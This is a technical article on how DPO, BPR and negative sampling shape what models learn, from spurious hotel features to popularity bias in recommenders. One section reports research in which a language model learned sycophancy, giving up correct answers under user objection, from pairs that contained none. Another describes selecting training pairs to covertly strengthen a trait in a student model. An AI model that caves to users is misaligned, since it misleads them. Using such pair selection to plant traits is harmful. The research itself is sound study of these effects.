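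Moya and colleagues used DPO to train a language model on synthetic preferences between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as the building's age and lobby size were merely correlated with quality in the training data. The model ranked 92% of new pairs correctly when the correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. The model had therefore applied a pattern from the training pairs to unseen hotels where that pattern no longer held.

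Their fix, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features and randomly labels one of the two as chosen. A model that relies on lobby size will be confidently wrong on about half of these pairs, so the loss pushes the weight on lobby size toward zero. The causal features are equal within each tie, so the ties don't push their weights toward zero. With ties, accuracy stayed at 92% on pairs like those in training and rose to 83% when the correlation was removed and to 87% when it was reversed.

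Building ties requires knowing which responses are equally good. This was easy for the synthetic hotels. Moya and colleagues built ties by hand or with simple rules based on known spurious features, and they describe building them at scale as an open problem. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) examines which ties to use.

### Sycophancy from pairs that contain none

A model can also learn a harmful habit from preference pairs in which no response shows that habit. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study had answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of 11 challenges, such as telling the model it was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model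 switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% afterwards.

The DPO data contained no example of this behaviour. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. In those, the user typically asked for an update that the previous answer had missed, and both responses included it.

Blank and colleagues traced the change to the models that had written the responses. In about half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Training on these pairs alone raised the trained model's rate of giving in from 12% to 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's responses became the chosen ones, training lowered the rate from 12% to 0.6%.

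The dot-product equation predicts this reversal, since swapping the labels flips the sign of $v_w - v_l$ and so of every change it produces. Across 15 student models trained on responses from different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' giving-in rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Training the student to imitate the chosen responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which suggests that most of the effect comes from the contrast with the rejected responses.

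The larger teachers were generally both more capable and more likely to give in, so a student may learn to resemble a larger model in many ways at once. Developers want some of those changes, which makes the unwanted ones hard to avoid with such pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related problem in which margins rose during DPO without a matching improvement in quality when the responses came from a single pair of models.

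*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) attributes such hidden transfer to the roughly linear structure of language models. Logit-linear selection uses this structure to choose training pairs. It gives a teacher model an instruction that describes a trait, measures how much the instruction widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and keeps the pairs with the largest increase. In a linear model, these are the pairs whose difference vectors point furthest in the direction of the trait. Training on each pair moves the model slightly in that direction, and the effect accumulates over thousands of pairs. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), DPO on pairs selected this way strengthened the trait more than DPO on randomly selected pairs, even though the student was a different model from the teacher.

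In the Olmo data, the signal for sycophancy was spread so evenly that selecting examples made little difference. Pairs that Blank and colleagues chose to maximize sycophancy produced about as much of it as random pairs. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspect examples had only a weak effect, although the same filtering method works against other unwanted behaviours.

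## How the choice of negatives creates or corrects popularity bias

In a recommender, the chosen items come from users' behaviour, but the developer decides which items to use as negatives. Most developers draw negatives at random from the items a user hasn't interacted with. Popular items then appear far more often as chosen items than as negatives, which raises their scores.

### The optimum when chosen and rejected items are independent draws

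Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, work out where DPO ends up under such a sampling rule. Suppose that for a prompt $x$ the chosen item follows a distribution $p(y \mid x)$, and the rejected item comes independently from a distribution $q(y \mid x)$. With enough pairs, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

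Their proof sets the derivative of the loss to zero. Taking two items at a time gives a shorter route. A training pair has $a$ as chosen and $b$ as rejected with probability $p(a)\,q(b)$, and the reverse with probability $p(b)\,q(a)$. The loss on these comparisons is lowest when $\sigma(s(a)-s(b))$ equals the share that $a$ wins, which means

$$s(a) - s(b) = \log\frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(b)\,q(a)} = \log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}$$

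The scores $s(y) = \log(p(y)/q(y))$ plus a constant satisfy this for all pairs of items at once, so no other scores give a lower loss. In DPO, $s$ is the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and solving for $\pi$ gives the formula. The margins stay finite because each item sometimes wins and sometimes loses, unlike in a dataset with a single label per pair.

Suppose users choose three items 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and negatives are sampled uniformly. The first item beats the third six times as often as it loses to it, so training multiplies the ratio of the first item's probability to the third's by $6^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 36 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 60 million when $\beta$ is 0.1.

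| Reference model | $\beta$ | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Already matches users' choices | 5 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Already matches users' choices | 1 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

With a uniform reference model, a $\beta$ of 1 reproduces the users' choices exactly, and only smaller values exaggerate them. Gao and colleagues limit their warning to $\beta$ between 0 and 1. In practice, the reference is a recommender that developers have already trained to imitate users' choices. It already favours popular items, and DPO with uniform negatives favours them again, so the exponent on $p$ becomes $1 + 1/\beta$. Every value of $\beta$ then exaggerates popularity, though large values do so only slightly.

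DPO's optimum depends on an item's probability among chosen items divided by its probability among negatives. If negatives follow the same distribution as chosen items, this ratio is 1 everywhere and the optimum is the reference model. If popular items appear more often as negatives than as chosen items, DPO makes them less likely.

The formula works only if every item has some chance of being chosen and some chance of being rejected. An item's probability goes to zero if it can be rejected but never chosen, and its ratio is infinite if it can be chosen but never rejected. When $p$ and $q$ are both zero, no comparison involves the item, so the ratio is undefined and the loss doesn't determine the item's probability. The formula also assumes independent draws, which is closer to how recommenders build pairs than to how people label two responses.

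### The cold-start experiment

Gao and colleagues tested the prediction by having a language model recommend items without any user history. Using data from MovieLens (films) and Goodreads (books), they sampled 100 items and sorted them into five groups by popularity. The model trained on 4,096 examples, with chosen items drawn according to popularity and negatives drawn at random. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen items, its recommendations leaned slightly toward the most popular group. After DPO, almost all of them came from that group.

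This task fits the formula's assumptions closely. Without a history, the prompts carry no information about taste, so $p$ is overall popularity. Any two given items are paired less than once on average in 4,096 pairs, but each item appears in about 80 pairs, which is enough to connect the comparisons. The experiment confirms the direction of the effect, but it did not test whether the measured shares match the formula's predictions. When nothing distinguishes one user from another, the most popular item is also the best single guess, so the model's loss of variety here did not necessarily make it less accurate.

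Gao and colleagues attribute exaggerated popularity to the KL penalty in the objective behind DPO, which tends to concentrate a model on the peaks of a distribution. The table above suggests more specific causes, since the same penalty doesn't exaggerate popularity when the reference is uniform and $\beta$ is 1. Concentration comes from the exponent $1/\beta$, a reference that is already skewed, and negatives that don't offset popularity.

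### Using the model's own recommendations as negatives

Gao and colleagues' remedy, SPRec, changes $q$. In each round, the current model recommends an item for every training example, and that item becomes the rejected response. The model then trains for one epoch to imitate users' real choices and for one epoch with DPO on the new pairs. An item that the model recommends too often also appears too often as a negative, so training lowers its probability.

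If $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of a round and serves as both the reference and the source of negatives, the formula gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is 1, $\pi_t$ cancels and one round restores the users' distribution. Smaller values of $\beta$ overshoot that distribution. Suppose the model recommends three items with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, but users choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the optimal probabilities are 0.48, 0.34 and 0.19, and when $\beta$ is 0.1, the least popular item gets 0.97. If every round ran to its optimum, the swings would grow from round to round for any $\beta$ below 0.5.

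Short rounds and the imitation step both counter overshooting. On three of four datasets, SPRec without the imitation step was the least accurate variant tested, and on MovieLens its accuracy fell steadily during training. Overshooting would produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, real user histories and the full catalogue of each dataset. They also included S-DPO, Chen and colleagues' method, which compares each chosen item with several random negatives at once. The table shows the share of each model's recommendations that went to its three most recommended items.

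| Dataset | Supervised fine-tuning | S-DPO | SPRec with random negatives | SPRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 25.6% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 15.1% |
| Goodreads | 31.7% | 32.7% | 33.8% | 21.7% |
| CDs and vinyl | 26.0% | 21.2% | 25.4% | 16.7% |
| Steam (games) | 39.1% | 35.1% | 25.3% | 25.6% |

Negatives from the model's own output reduced concentration on every dataset, but random negatives did just as well on Steam, so the model's own negatives aren't always better. Random negatives also didn't reproduce the extreme concentration seen in the cold-start test. S-DPO had a lower top-three share than supervised fine-tuning on three of the four datasets, although the MovieLens difference is small enough to be due to chance.

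In a smaller test on MovieLens, Gao and colleagues replaced a growing proportion of the model's own recommendations, used as negatives, with random negatives. Diversity and accuracy both declined steadily. Adding more of the model's top recommendations as negatives increased diversity and left accuracy stable. However, using the model's recommendations as negatives may reduce accuracy on other datasets. On Goodreads, the correct item was among SPRec's top five in 33 of 1,000 test cases, compared with 42 for the version with random negatives, though this difference could be due to chance.

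### The older case against BPR

Researchers criticized BPR for favouring popular items before anyone had trained a recommender with DPO. In *Cross Pairwise Ranking for Unbiased Item Recommendation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that users buy or click on an item only if they like it and have come across it. The probability of an interaction is therefore the probability that the user likes the item times the probability that they have seen it, given that they would like it. Shops and video services show popular items to more people, so these items get more interactions than less popular items that users like equally well.

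BPR doesn't separate a user's chance of liking an item from their chance of coming across it. With uniform negatives, $q$ is the same for all items, so the best BPR score is $\log p$ plus a constant. Suppose a user has a 60% chance of liking an obscure film and a 10% chance of coming across it, but a 30% chance of liking a famous film and an 80% chance of coming across it. The interaction probabilities are 6% and 24%, so BPR learns to score the famous film higher by $\log 4$, or about 1.39, even though the user is half as likely to like it.

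Wan and colleagues reach this conclusion with a cruder proof, which assumes that an interaction happens exactly when its probability exceeds a fixed threshold. The $p/q$ argument does not need that assumption.

In this argument, the scores reproduce the data faithfully, but the data reflect users' tastes poorly. DPO with a skewed reference or a small $\beta$ adds a separate problem by exaggerating differences in the data. A recommender that shows only its highest-scoring items has a similar effect, even if its scores are faithful. When Wan and colleagues divided items into four groups with equal numbers of training interactions, BPR recommended items from the two more popular groups more often than those groups' share of the interactions.

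Their alternative loss compares two users at a time. User $u_1$ has chosen item $i_1$ but not $i_2$, and user $u_2$ has chosen $i_2$ but not $i_1$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPR}} = -\sum \log \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat{x}_{u_1 i_1} + \hat{x}_{u_2 i_2} - \hat{x}_{u_1 i_2} - \hat{x}_{u_2 i_1}\big)\Big)$$

The loss uses each item as a negative exactly as often as it uses it as the chosen item. Each item therefore appears in the loss once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so anything that raises its score equally for all users cancels. Popularity cancels completely if the chance of a user seeing an item is the product of a user factor, an item factor and a power of how much the user likes the item.

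The drawback is that this constraint is weaker. If $u_1$'s score for the chosen item is 3 higher than for the other one, and $u_2$'s is 1 lower, the sum of the differences is positive and the loss is fairly small, even though $u_2$'s items are in the wrong order.

With matrix factorization, the new loss cut the average number of interactions per recommended item from 4,084 to 1,138 on MovieLens and from 3,341 to 1,204 on Netflix data, but only from 436 to 359 on a dataset of fashion clicks. Recall, the proportion of a user's held-out items that appear in the top 20, rose from 0.158 to 0.200 on MovieLens and from 0.126 to 0.151 on Netflix. Wan and colleagues undersampled popular items in the test sets to approximate users' tastes without exposure effects, so a model that favours popular items would score higher on an ordinary test set.

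### A popularity direction in the item vectors

In *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trace the bias to the item vectors. They defined a popularity direction by subtracting the average vector of the least popular items from that of the most popular. In a model trained with BPR on MovieLens, an item's position along this direction had a 0.99 correlation with its popularity.

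Counting updates explains the popularity bias. BPR moves an item's vector toward the user's vector each time the item is chosen, and away each time it is a negative. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 interactions and 1,000 items, and training draws one uniform negative per interaction. In one pass, BPR moves every item away from users about 100 times. It moves an item with 5,000 interactions toward users 5,000 times, but an item with 20 interactions only 20 times.

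The many users who choose a popular item resemble the user population as a whole, so their pushes on its vector add up along the average user vector. A niche item is chosen by a few users with particular tastes, so their pushes point in a different direction. The vectors of popular items therefore align in one direction, and most users get higher scores for all of these items. The proof covers early training and assumes that the average user vector is not zero and keeps a stable direction.

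The bias comes from the loss and the sampling rule together. Liu and colleagues call it an intrinsic product of BPR, but their lemma supports a narrower claim because it assumes negatives are sampled uniformly. If negatives were sampled in proportion to popularity, the item with 5,000 interactions would get about 5,000 pushes up and 5,000 down, and much of the effect would cancel.

The correction leaves the item vectors alone and learns two numbers for each user. One sets how far the user's vector moves along a preference direction, computed from the items in the user's history that the model already scores highest. The other sets how far it moves along the popularity direction. The first adjustment applies only to the chosen item's score and the second only to the negative's, and the final user vector combines the two. On data from the shopping site Tmall, the correction reduced the average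 popularity of the top ten recommendations by 34% for matrix factorization and by 21% to 47% for four other models, while accuracy rose in all five.

The correction raised matrix factorization's mean reciprocal rank, which rewards placing a correct item near the top, from 0.0599 to 0.0677. In an ablation, leaving the popularity adjustment out of the final vector reduced the score only to 0.0672, but leaving out the preference adjustment reduced it to 0.0591. Most of the gain therefore came from giving personal taste more weight, which weakens the claim that the popularity direction had held accuracy back.

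### Why S-DPO can reduce popularity bias

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, report a result that seems to contradict the cold-start experiment. They compared a supervised model with S-DPO and with their own method, NAPO, which reuses negatives across similar users and adjusts the target margin. On Goodreads and on LastFM, a music-listening dataset, both methods gave more accurate recommendations than the supervised model and favored popular items less. NAPO outperformed S-DPO on both measures.

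The number of negatives is one possible explanation, since S-DPO used three for each chosen item. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{S\text{-}DPO}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(y_w)}}{e^{s(y_w)} + \sum_{l} e^{s(y_l)}}$$

where $s$ is the implicit reward and the sum covers the negatives. If someone shuffles the chosen item among its independently drawn negatives, the probability that item $a$ was the chosen one is

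$$\frac{p(a)/q(a)}{\sum_{c} p(c)/q(c)}$$

where $c$ runs over all the items in the set. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces this probability, so the best score is again $\log(p/q)$ plus a constant, for any number of negatives. More negatives can change the course of training but not its destination.

How training unfolds could still matter in a short run. S-DPO divides the downward push among the negatives according to their implicit rewards. If three negatives have implicit rewards of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79% of the push. A popular item whose probability has risen since the start of training is therefore pushed down harder whenever it is drawn as a negative. But SPRec's single random negatives also did not reproduce the cold-start concentration in the full task, so the number of negatives is unlikely to be the main reason.

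The source of the negatives doesn't distinguish the experiments either. S-DPO and the cold-start test both draw negatives at random. NAPO reuses the negatives of other users in the same batch, but those were also drawn at random, so popular items are no more likely to be among them.

The two measures of bias differ. For each recommendation, Ding and colleagues take the logarithm of the item's popularity and subtract the average for the items in the user's history. Gao and colleagues' top-three share measures only repetition among recommendations, not popularity in the data. A model that recommends the same moderately popular book to everyone has a top-three share of 100%, but can have no bias on Ding and colleagues' measure if users' histories consist of equally popular books. Still, S-DPO lowered the top-three share on most of Gao and colleagues' datasets, so the two measures usually change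 in the same direction in the full task.

The user information available to the model seems to explain more. Suppose half the users are drama fans and half are comedy fans. Every user chooses a certain blockbuster 40% of the time, a film of their favourite kind 50% of the time and one of the other kind 10% of the time. The table applies the $p/q$ formula with a uniform reference, uniform negatives and $\beta = 0.1$.

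| | Blockbuster | Drama | Comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of all users together | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DPO optimum without user histories | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Choices of drama fans | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| DPO optimum for drama fans | 0.10 | 0.90 | below 0.01 |

Without histories, DPO exaggerates what is popular overall, and the blockbuster's share rises from 40% to 90%. Adding histories makes DPO exaggerate what each user is most likely to choose instead, and the blockbuster's share falls to 10%, even though the loss, the negatives and $\beta$ are the same. Histories would not help if the blockbuster were every user's first choice, so their effect should vary between datasets, as it does in Gao and colleagues' results. Gao and colleagues ran tasks with and without histories but used different measures for the two, so a direct test of this explanation is still missing.

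The format of Ding and colleagues' task may also have contributed. As in Chen and colleagues' set-up, the model picks from a short list containing the correct item and 20 random ones. This version of Goodreads has 4,500 books, so a given bestseller appears in fewer than one in 200 of the lists where it isn't the correct answer, and the model can't recommend it to everyone.

Higher accuracy also changes the bias measure in such a task. NAPO picked the correct item in about 75% of cases on Goodreads and 70% on LastFM, and for those answers the measure reflects only how popular the users' real choices were. Some of the reported reduction in bias could therefore come from the model making fewer mistakes. That would be a real improvement, but not evidence that S-DPO or NAPO counteracts popularity itself.

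### Random, popularity-based, in-batch and mixed negatives

Recommender developers usually choose $q$ in one of several ways. Popularity-based sampling draws items in proportion to how often users choose them. In-batch sampling uses the chosen items of other examples in the same training batch, which gives roughly the same distribution without a separate draw. Mixed sampling combines in-batch and random negatives. The table shows $p/q$ for three items, ignoring differences between users. The third column uses an equal mix of in-batch and random negatives.

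| Popularity relative to the average item | Random negatives | Mixed negatives | Popularity-based negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 100 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1 |

Popularity-based negatives remove popularity from the score, which then measures how much more likely this user is than an average user to choose the item. Suppose a user has a 60% chance of choosing a popular item that 40% of users choose, and a 3% chance of choosing a rare item that 1% choose. The ratios are 1.5 and 3, so the rare item ranks first, although the user is 20 times as likely to choose the popular one. Mixed sampling caps the advantage of very popular items at a factor of two while still ranking rare items lower.

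*Evaluating Performance and Bias of Negative Sampling in Large-Scale Sequential Recommendation Models* (2024) compared these rules in SASRec, a recommender that predicts the next item from a user's past ones. The model is trained to classify items as chosen or negative instead of comparing pairs, but the score that minimizes its loss is also $\log(p/q)$ plus a constant. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct item ranked in the top ten, averaged over 20 runs. The head contains the most popular 2% of MovieLens items and 5% of Amazon beauty products. The tail contains the least popular 91% and 76%, respectively.

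| Dataset | Negatives | All | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Random | 1.04 | 3.06 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| MovieLens | Popularity-based | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| MovieLens | In-batch | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| MovieLens | Mixed | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1.13 |
| Beauty products | Random | 1.44 | 4.41 | 1.49 | 0.10 |
| Beauty products | Popularity-based | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.46 |
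| Beauty products | In-batch | 1.37 | 2.80 | 2.11 | 0.34 |
| Beauty products | Mixed | 1.47 | 2.96 | 2.36 | 0.34 |

Random and popularity-based negatives produce different results, as the formula predicts. With random negatives, the beauty recommender found head items 44 times as often as tail items. Popularity-based negatives reduced this ratio to two, mostly by making the model worse at recommending head items, and overall accuracy fell by almost half. On MovieLens, switching to popularity-based negatives took the model from doing better on head items to doing better on tail items.

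Other rows fit less well. In-batch and popularity-based negatives follow nearly the same distribution, but on MovieLens in-batch sampling almost eliminated correct recommendations of head items, while popularity-based sampling kept some. The study suggests that in-batch draws are less random and penalize frequent items too heavily. Mixed sampling should fall between random and popularity-based sampling for head items, and it does on the beauty data but not on MovieLens. Results on a third dataset, from an online shop, varied too much between runs for firm conclusions.

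The study also tested adaptive sampling, which draws a pool of negatives and keeps only those the model currently scores highest. Adaptive sampling from a mixed pool gave the best overall accuracy on all three datasets, with 1.10% on MovieLens, 2.33% on beauty products and 4.19% on the online shop's data. Its effect on popularity bias depended on the data. Accuracy was fairly even across the popularity bands on MovieLens, at 0.80% for the head and 1.19% for the tail, but very uneven on beauty products, at 7.14% for the head and 0.27% for the tail.

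Hard negatives, which the model is likely to confuse with correct answers, therefore don't reliably correct popularity bias, even though SPRec relies on a similar idea. SPRec uses an item that the model recommended, so a bestseller becomes a negative whenever the model recommends it wrongly. Adaptive sampling can use a bestseller as a negative only if it is in the pool, and most of the mixed version's pool was drawn at random.

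### How many negatives help

The optimum doesn't depend on the number of negatives, but a model trained on limited data may learn more from several comparisons than from one. In Chen and colleagues' tests on LastFM, accuracy kept improving as they increased the number of negatives from 1 to 15. To separate the effect of extra negatives from that of the softmax loss, they also ran ordinary DPO with three negatives in separate pairs. The table shows how often each model picked the correct item from the list.

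| Dataset | DPO, one negative | DPO, three negatives | S-DPO, three negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | 63.4% | 64.1% | 64.8% |
| Goodreads | 63.8% | 66.3% | 66.6% |
| MovieLens | 49.5% | 49.5% | 52.6% |

On Goodreads, nearly all of the gain came from having more negatives. The softmax loss seems to matter most on MovieLens, but that dataset has only 943 user histories, and a tenth of them are used for testing. The gain there of about three percentage points is three more correct answers out of 95.

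Extra negatives stopped helping sooner in NAPO. Its accuracy fluctuated as Ding and colleagues drew more negatives per user, and drawing three, which sharing expanded to 33, brought no further gain. Those 33 may be less varied than they appear, because when NAPO borrows a negative from another user, it reuses the probability that the model gave the item for that other user. Training therefore pushes the item down in the other user's context, where it was already a negative. Sharing changes the weight of existing combinations of user and item but adds no new ones. It still raised S-DPO's accuracy on Goodreads from 66.6% to 74.1%, so reweighting alone can help.

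Drawing more random negatives also increases the chance of rejecting an item the user would have liked. If a user would enjoy 1% of the catalogue, a single random negative is a mistake 1% of the time, but a set of 15 contains at least one mistake 14% of the time, and a set of 209 does so 88% of the time. The softmax loss can make these mistakes more harmful because it pushes down hardest on negatives with high implicit rewards, which are more likely to suit the user.

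Previous research on SASRec found that more random negatives improved accuracy. *Evaluating Performance and Bias of Negative Sampling in Large-Scale Sequential Recommendation Models* found no steady improvement when it trained on earlier interactions and tested on later ones. It attributes the difference to how the previous research split the data, which let information from the test period leak into training, and advises developers to tune the number of negatives for each dataset.

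## Items that never serve as negatives

When BPR draws its negatives from the whole catalogue, as Rendle and colleagues do, training sometimes lowers each item's score, even if nobody has bought the item. Training never raises the score of an item nobody has bought, so the item sinks toward the bottom of every user's ranking. This may be unfair to a new product, but the loss at least determines its rank.

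Some industrial recommenders take negatives only from the log of past interactions. An item missing from the log has no term in the loss, and the $p/q$ formula does not determine its scores. Those scores can still change during training, which is called unobserved-item drift. How they change depends on how the model represents the item.

If every item has its own vector, an item missing from the log keeps its random starting vector. Users' scores for it still change because their own vectors move. These scores usually stay near zero because starting vectors are short, but a score near zero ranks high if training pushes most of the catalogue below it. Suppose the item's starting vector has a length of 0.1 and a trained user vector has a length of 3. The user's score for the item then lies between −0.3 and 0.3. If 9,500 of 10,000 other items score below −0.3, the untouched item ranks in the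 top 501, whatever its quality.

Even the rankings of items with a few interactions can depend heavily on the random start. *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems* (2021) compared ten copies of a matrix factorization model trained on the same data with different random seeds. On three of five datasets, the copies' top-ten lists overlapped by less than 50%. On a dataset of book ratings, the overlap was below 30%, which corresponds to fewer than five shared titles in two lists of ten.

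Many large recommenders instead compute an item's vector from features such as its category and description. Updates for logged items then carry over to unlogged ones through the shared weights, in the direction that the dot-product equation gives. A puzzle game that nobody has installed gets a vector similar to those of successful puzzle games, so the recommender scores it highly for people who like such games. Even if the game is bad, nothing in the training data lowers that score.

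### How in-batch sampling leaves items out

Such recommenders often use a two-tower model, in which one network turns the query (the user and the situation) into a vector, another does the same for the item, and the score is the dot product of the two. In-batch negatives suit this design because they reuse item vectors the model has already computed. In a batch of 2,048 logged examples, each query can use the other 2,047 items as negatives.

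Liu, Lin and Lin (2026), in *Examining the Bias of In-Batch Sampling in Similarity Learning with Two-Tower Models*, worked out which loss this procedure minimizes on average. Let $N$ be the number of interactions in the log, $n$ the number in a batch, $a_u$ the number for user $u$ and $b_i$ the number for item $i$. If each recorded interaction has a weight of 1 as a positive example, a pair of user and item without an interaction has the following weight as a negative:

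$$\frac{n-1}{N-1}\;a_u\,b_i$$

Training on all possible pairs would give each item a weight of 1 as a negative. With 100,000 interactions in the log and 1,000 in a batch, each batch contains a fraction of about 0.01 of the log. For a user with 50 interactions, an item with 2,000 interactions then has a weight of about 1,000 as a negative, an item with two has a weight of about 1, and an item with none has a weight of zero.

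The same procedure also lowers the scores of items the user did choose. When two users who chose the same bestseller are in the same batch, each user's copy serves as a negative for the other. In the example, a recorded interaction between the user with 50 interactions and the item with 2,000 has a weight of 1 as a positive and nearly 1,000 as a negative.

To test the effect of these weights, Liu, Lin and Lin designed a loss that divides them out and compared it with in-batch sampling on film ratings and legal document labelling. They used very small learning rates so that differences in convergence would not distort the results. Precision varied widely across batch sizes with ordinary in-batch sampling but was stable with the corrected loss. Versions that kept the popularity factor $a_u b_i$ did consistently worse than the matching versions without it, especially on the film data, where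 the factor averages 12,641, against 115 for the documents. The experiments used small linear models and losses that score one pair at a time, so they don't directly test pairwise losses.

Reweighting can't help an item with no interactions, because the term it would reweight never occurs in the loss. *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier correction, developed for YouTube, that estimates how often each video occurs in the training stream and corrects the loss accordingly. It improved recommendations in live tests, but it can't help a video that never occurs in the stream, for the same reason.

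### Mixed negatives at Google Play

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed Negative Sampling for Learning Two-tower Neural Networks in Recommendations*, tested a remedy in Google's app store, which recommends other apps when a user looks at one. A retrieval stage selects hundreds of candidates from millions of apps, and a second model then ranks them. The researchers trained two-tower models for the retrieval stage on pairs of a query and the app the user installed next.

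With mixed negatives, apps drawn uniformly from the store serve as negatives for every query in the batch, so training can lower the score of any app, including those nobody has installed.

Each model was trained on 30 days of logs and tested on the following day, for seven consecutive test days. Recall@100 is the share of test cases in which the app the user installed was among the model's top 100. All three models used 2,048 negatives at a time.

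| Model | Recall@10 | Recall@50 | Recall@100 | High-quality installs in the live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production model | 0.428 | 0.723 | 0.835 | baseline |
| Two-tower, in-batch negatives | 0.399 | 0.644 | 0.729 | −1.46% |
| Two-tower, half in-batch and half uniform negatives | 0.447 | 0.747 | 0.859 | +1.54% |

The model with in-batch negatives did worse than the production model, even though it also had information about the apps' content. Yang and colleagues found that it retrieved quite a few irrelevant, rarely installed apps. They concluded that low-quality apps had not appeared as negatives often enough for training to demote them.

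The live test ran for two weeks, with 1% of users in each group. An install counted as high-quality if the user then used the app and didn't remove it within a day. The two new models differed by about 3%, much less than the difference in recall. The ranking stage probably filtered out many of the irrelevant apps before users saw them.

Yang and colleagues then varied the number of uniform negatives while keeping 1,024 logged examples in each batch:

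| Uniform negatives | Share of the batch | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 50% | 0.859 |
| 2,048 | 67% | 0.858 |
| 4,096 | 80% | 0.868 |
| 8,192 | 89% | 0.894 |
| 12,000 | 92% | 0.864 |
| 16,000 | 94% | 0.858 |

Recall peaked at 8,192 uniform negatives and fell with more. Yang and colleagues suspect that the larger samples come too close to a uniform distribution, which differs from the distribution the model is used on. This may not be the whole explanation, because the entire gain in recall disappears while the uniform share rises only from 89% to 94%. In the early part of the table, the total number of negatives grows along with the uniform share, so it is unclear which of the two raised recall.

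The experiment shows that drawing negatives only from the log can damage a large recommender, and that uniform negatives can repair the damage. It is weaker evidence about drift in apps that never served as negatives. The comparison with the production model confounds the sampling rule with item features, because only the two-tower models had content features. Comparing the two-tower models with each other avoids that problem, but uniform negatives also change the weights of apps already in the log. Popular apps, for example, make up a smaller share of the negatives. The training method's correction for sampling frequency should offset only part of this change.

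Results from smaller datasets suggest that the changed weights matter. In the SASRec comparison of sampling rules, mixed negatives also gave better overall accuracy than in-batch negatives on MovieLens. That dataset is built from recorded interactions, so few if any items would be missing from the log.

Recall is also an indirect measure of drift. The correct answers in the test all come from the log, so an app with no installs can affect recall only by displacing another app from the top 100. Yang and colleagues did not report a direct test, which would keep the features and the weights of logged apps fixed and track the scores of unlogged apps during training.

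Online shops have adopted similar mixtures. The product search system described in *Towards Personalized and Semantic Retrieval* (2020) combines in-batch and uniform negatives in an adjustable ratio.

### Results that users saw but did not click

An item can serve as a negative for some queries but never for the queries where it would be a bad answer. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search*, had this problem with a model that searches for people, groups and events. Their loss, like BPR, compares a preferred result with a negative, and it falls to zero once the preferred (clicked) result is closer to the query than the negative by a set margin.

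One study compared two kinds of negatives: random documents, and results that the search engine had shown in the same session but the user had not clicked. Recall in people search was 55 percentage points lower with the unclicked results, even though they seem more informative because the user had a chance to choose them.

Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to how closely the unclicked results match the query. Someone who searches for "John Smith" mostly sees people called John Smith, so training against the ones the user didn't click teaches the model to use other clues, such as location and mutual friends. This training never compares the right John Smith with someone of a completely different name, although nearly everyone in the index has a different name. Consistent with this explanation, another of their experiments found that models trained only on hard negatives, taken from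 the top results of an earlier model, gave more weight to features other than text and became worse at matching names.

Wrong labels may account for part of the 55 points. A user who clicks one result may also have been happy with another. The same study found that treating every displayed result as a positive example worked as well as using only the clicked ones, which suggests that many unclicked results were relevant. Using them as negatives would then lower the scores of good answers.

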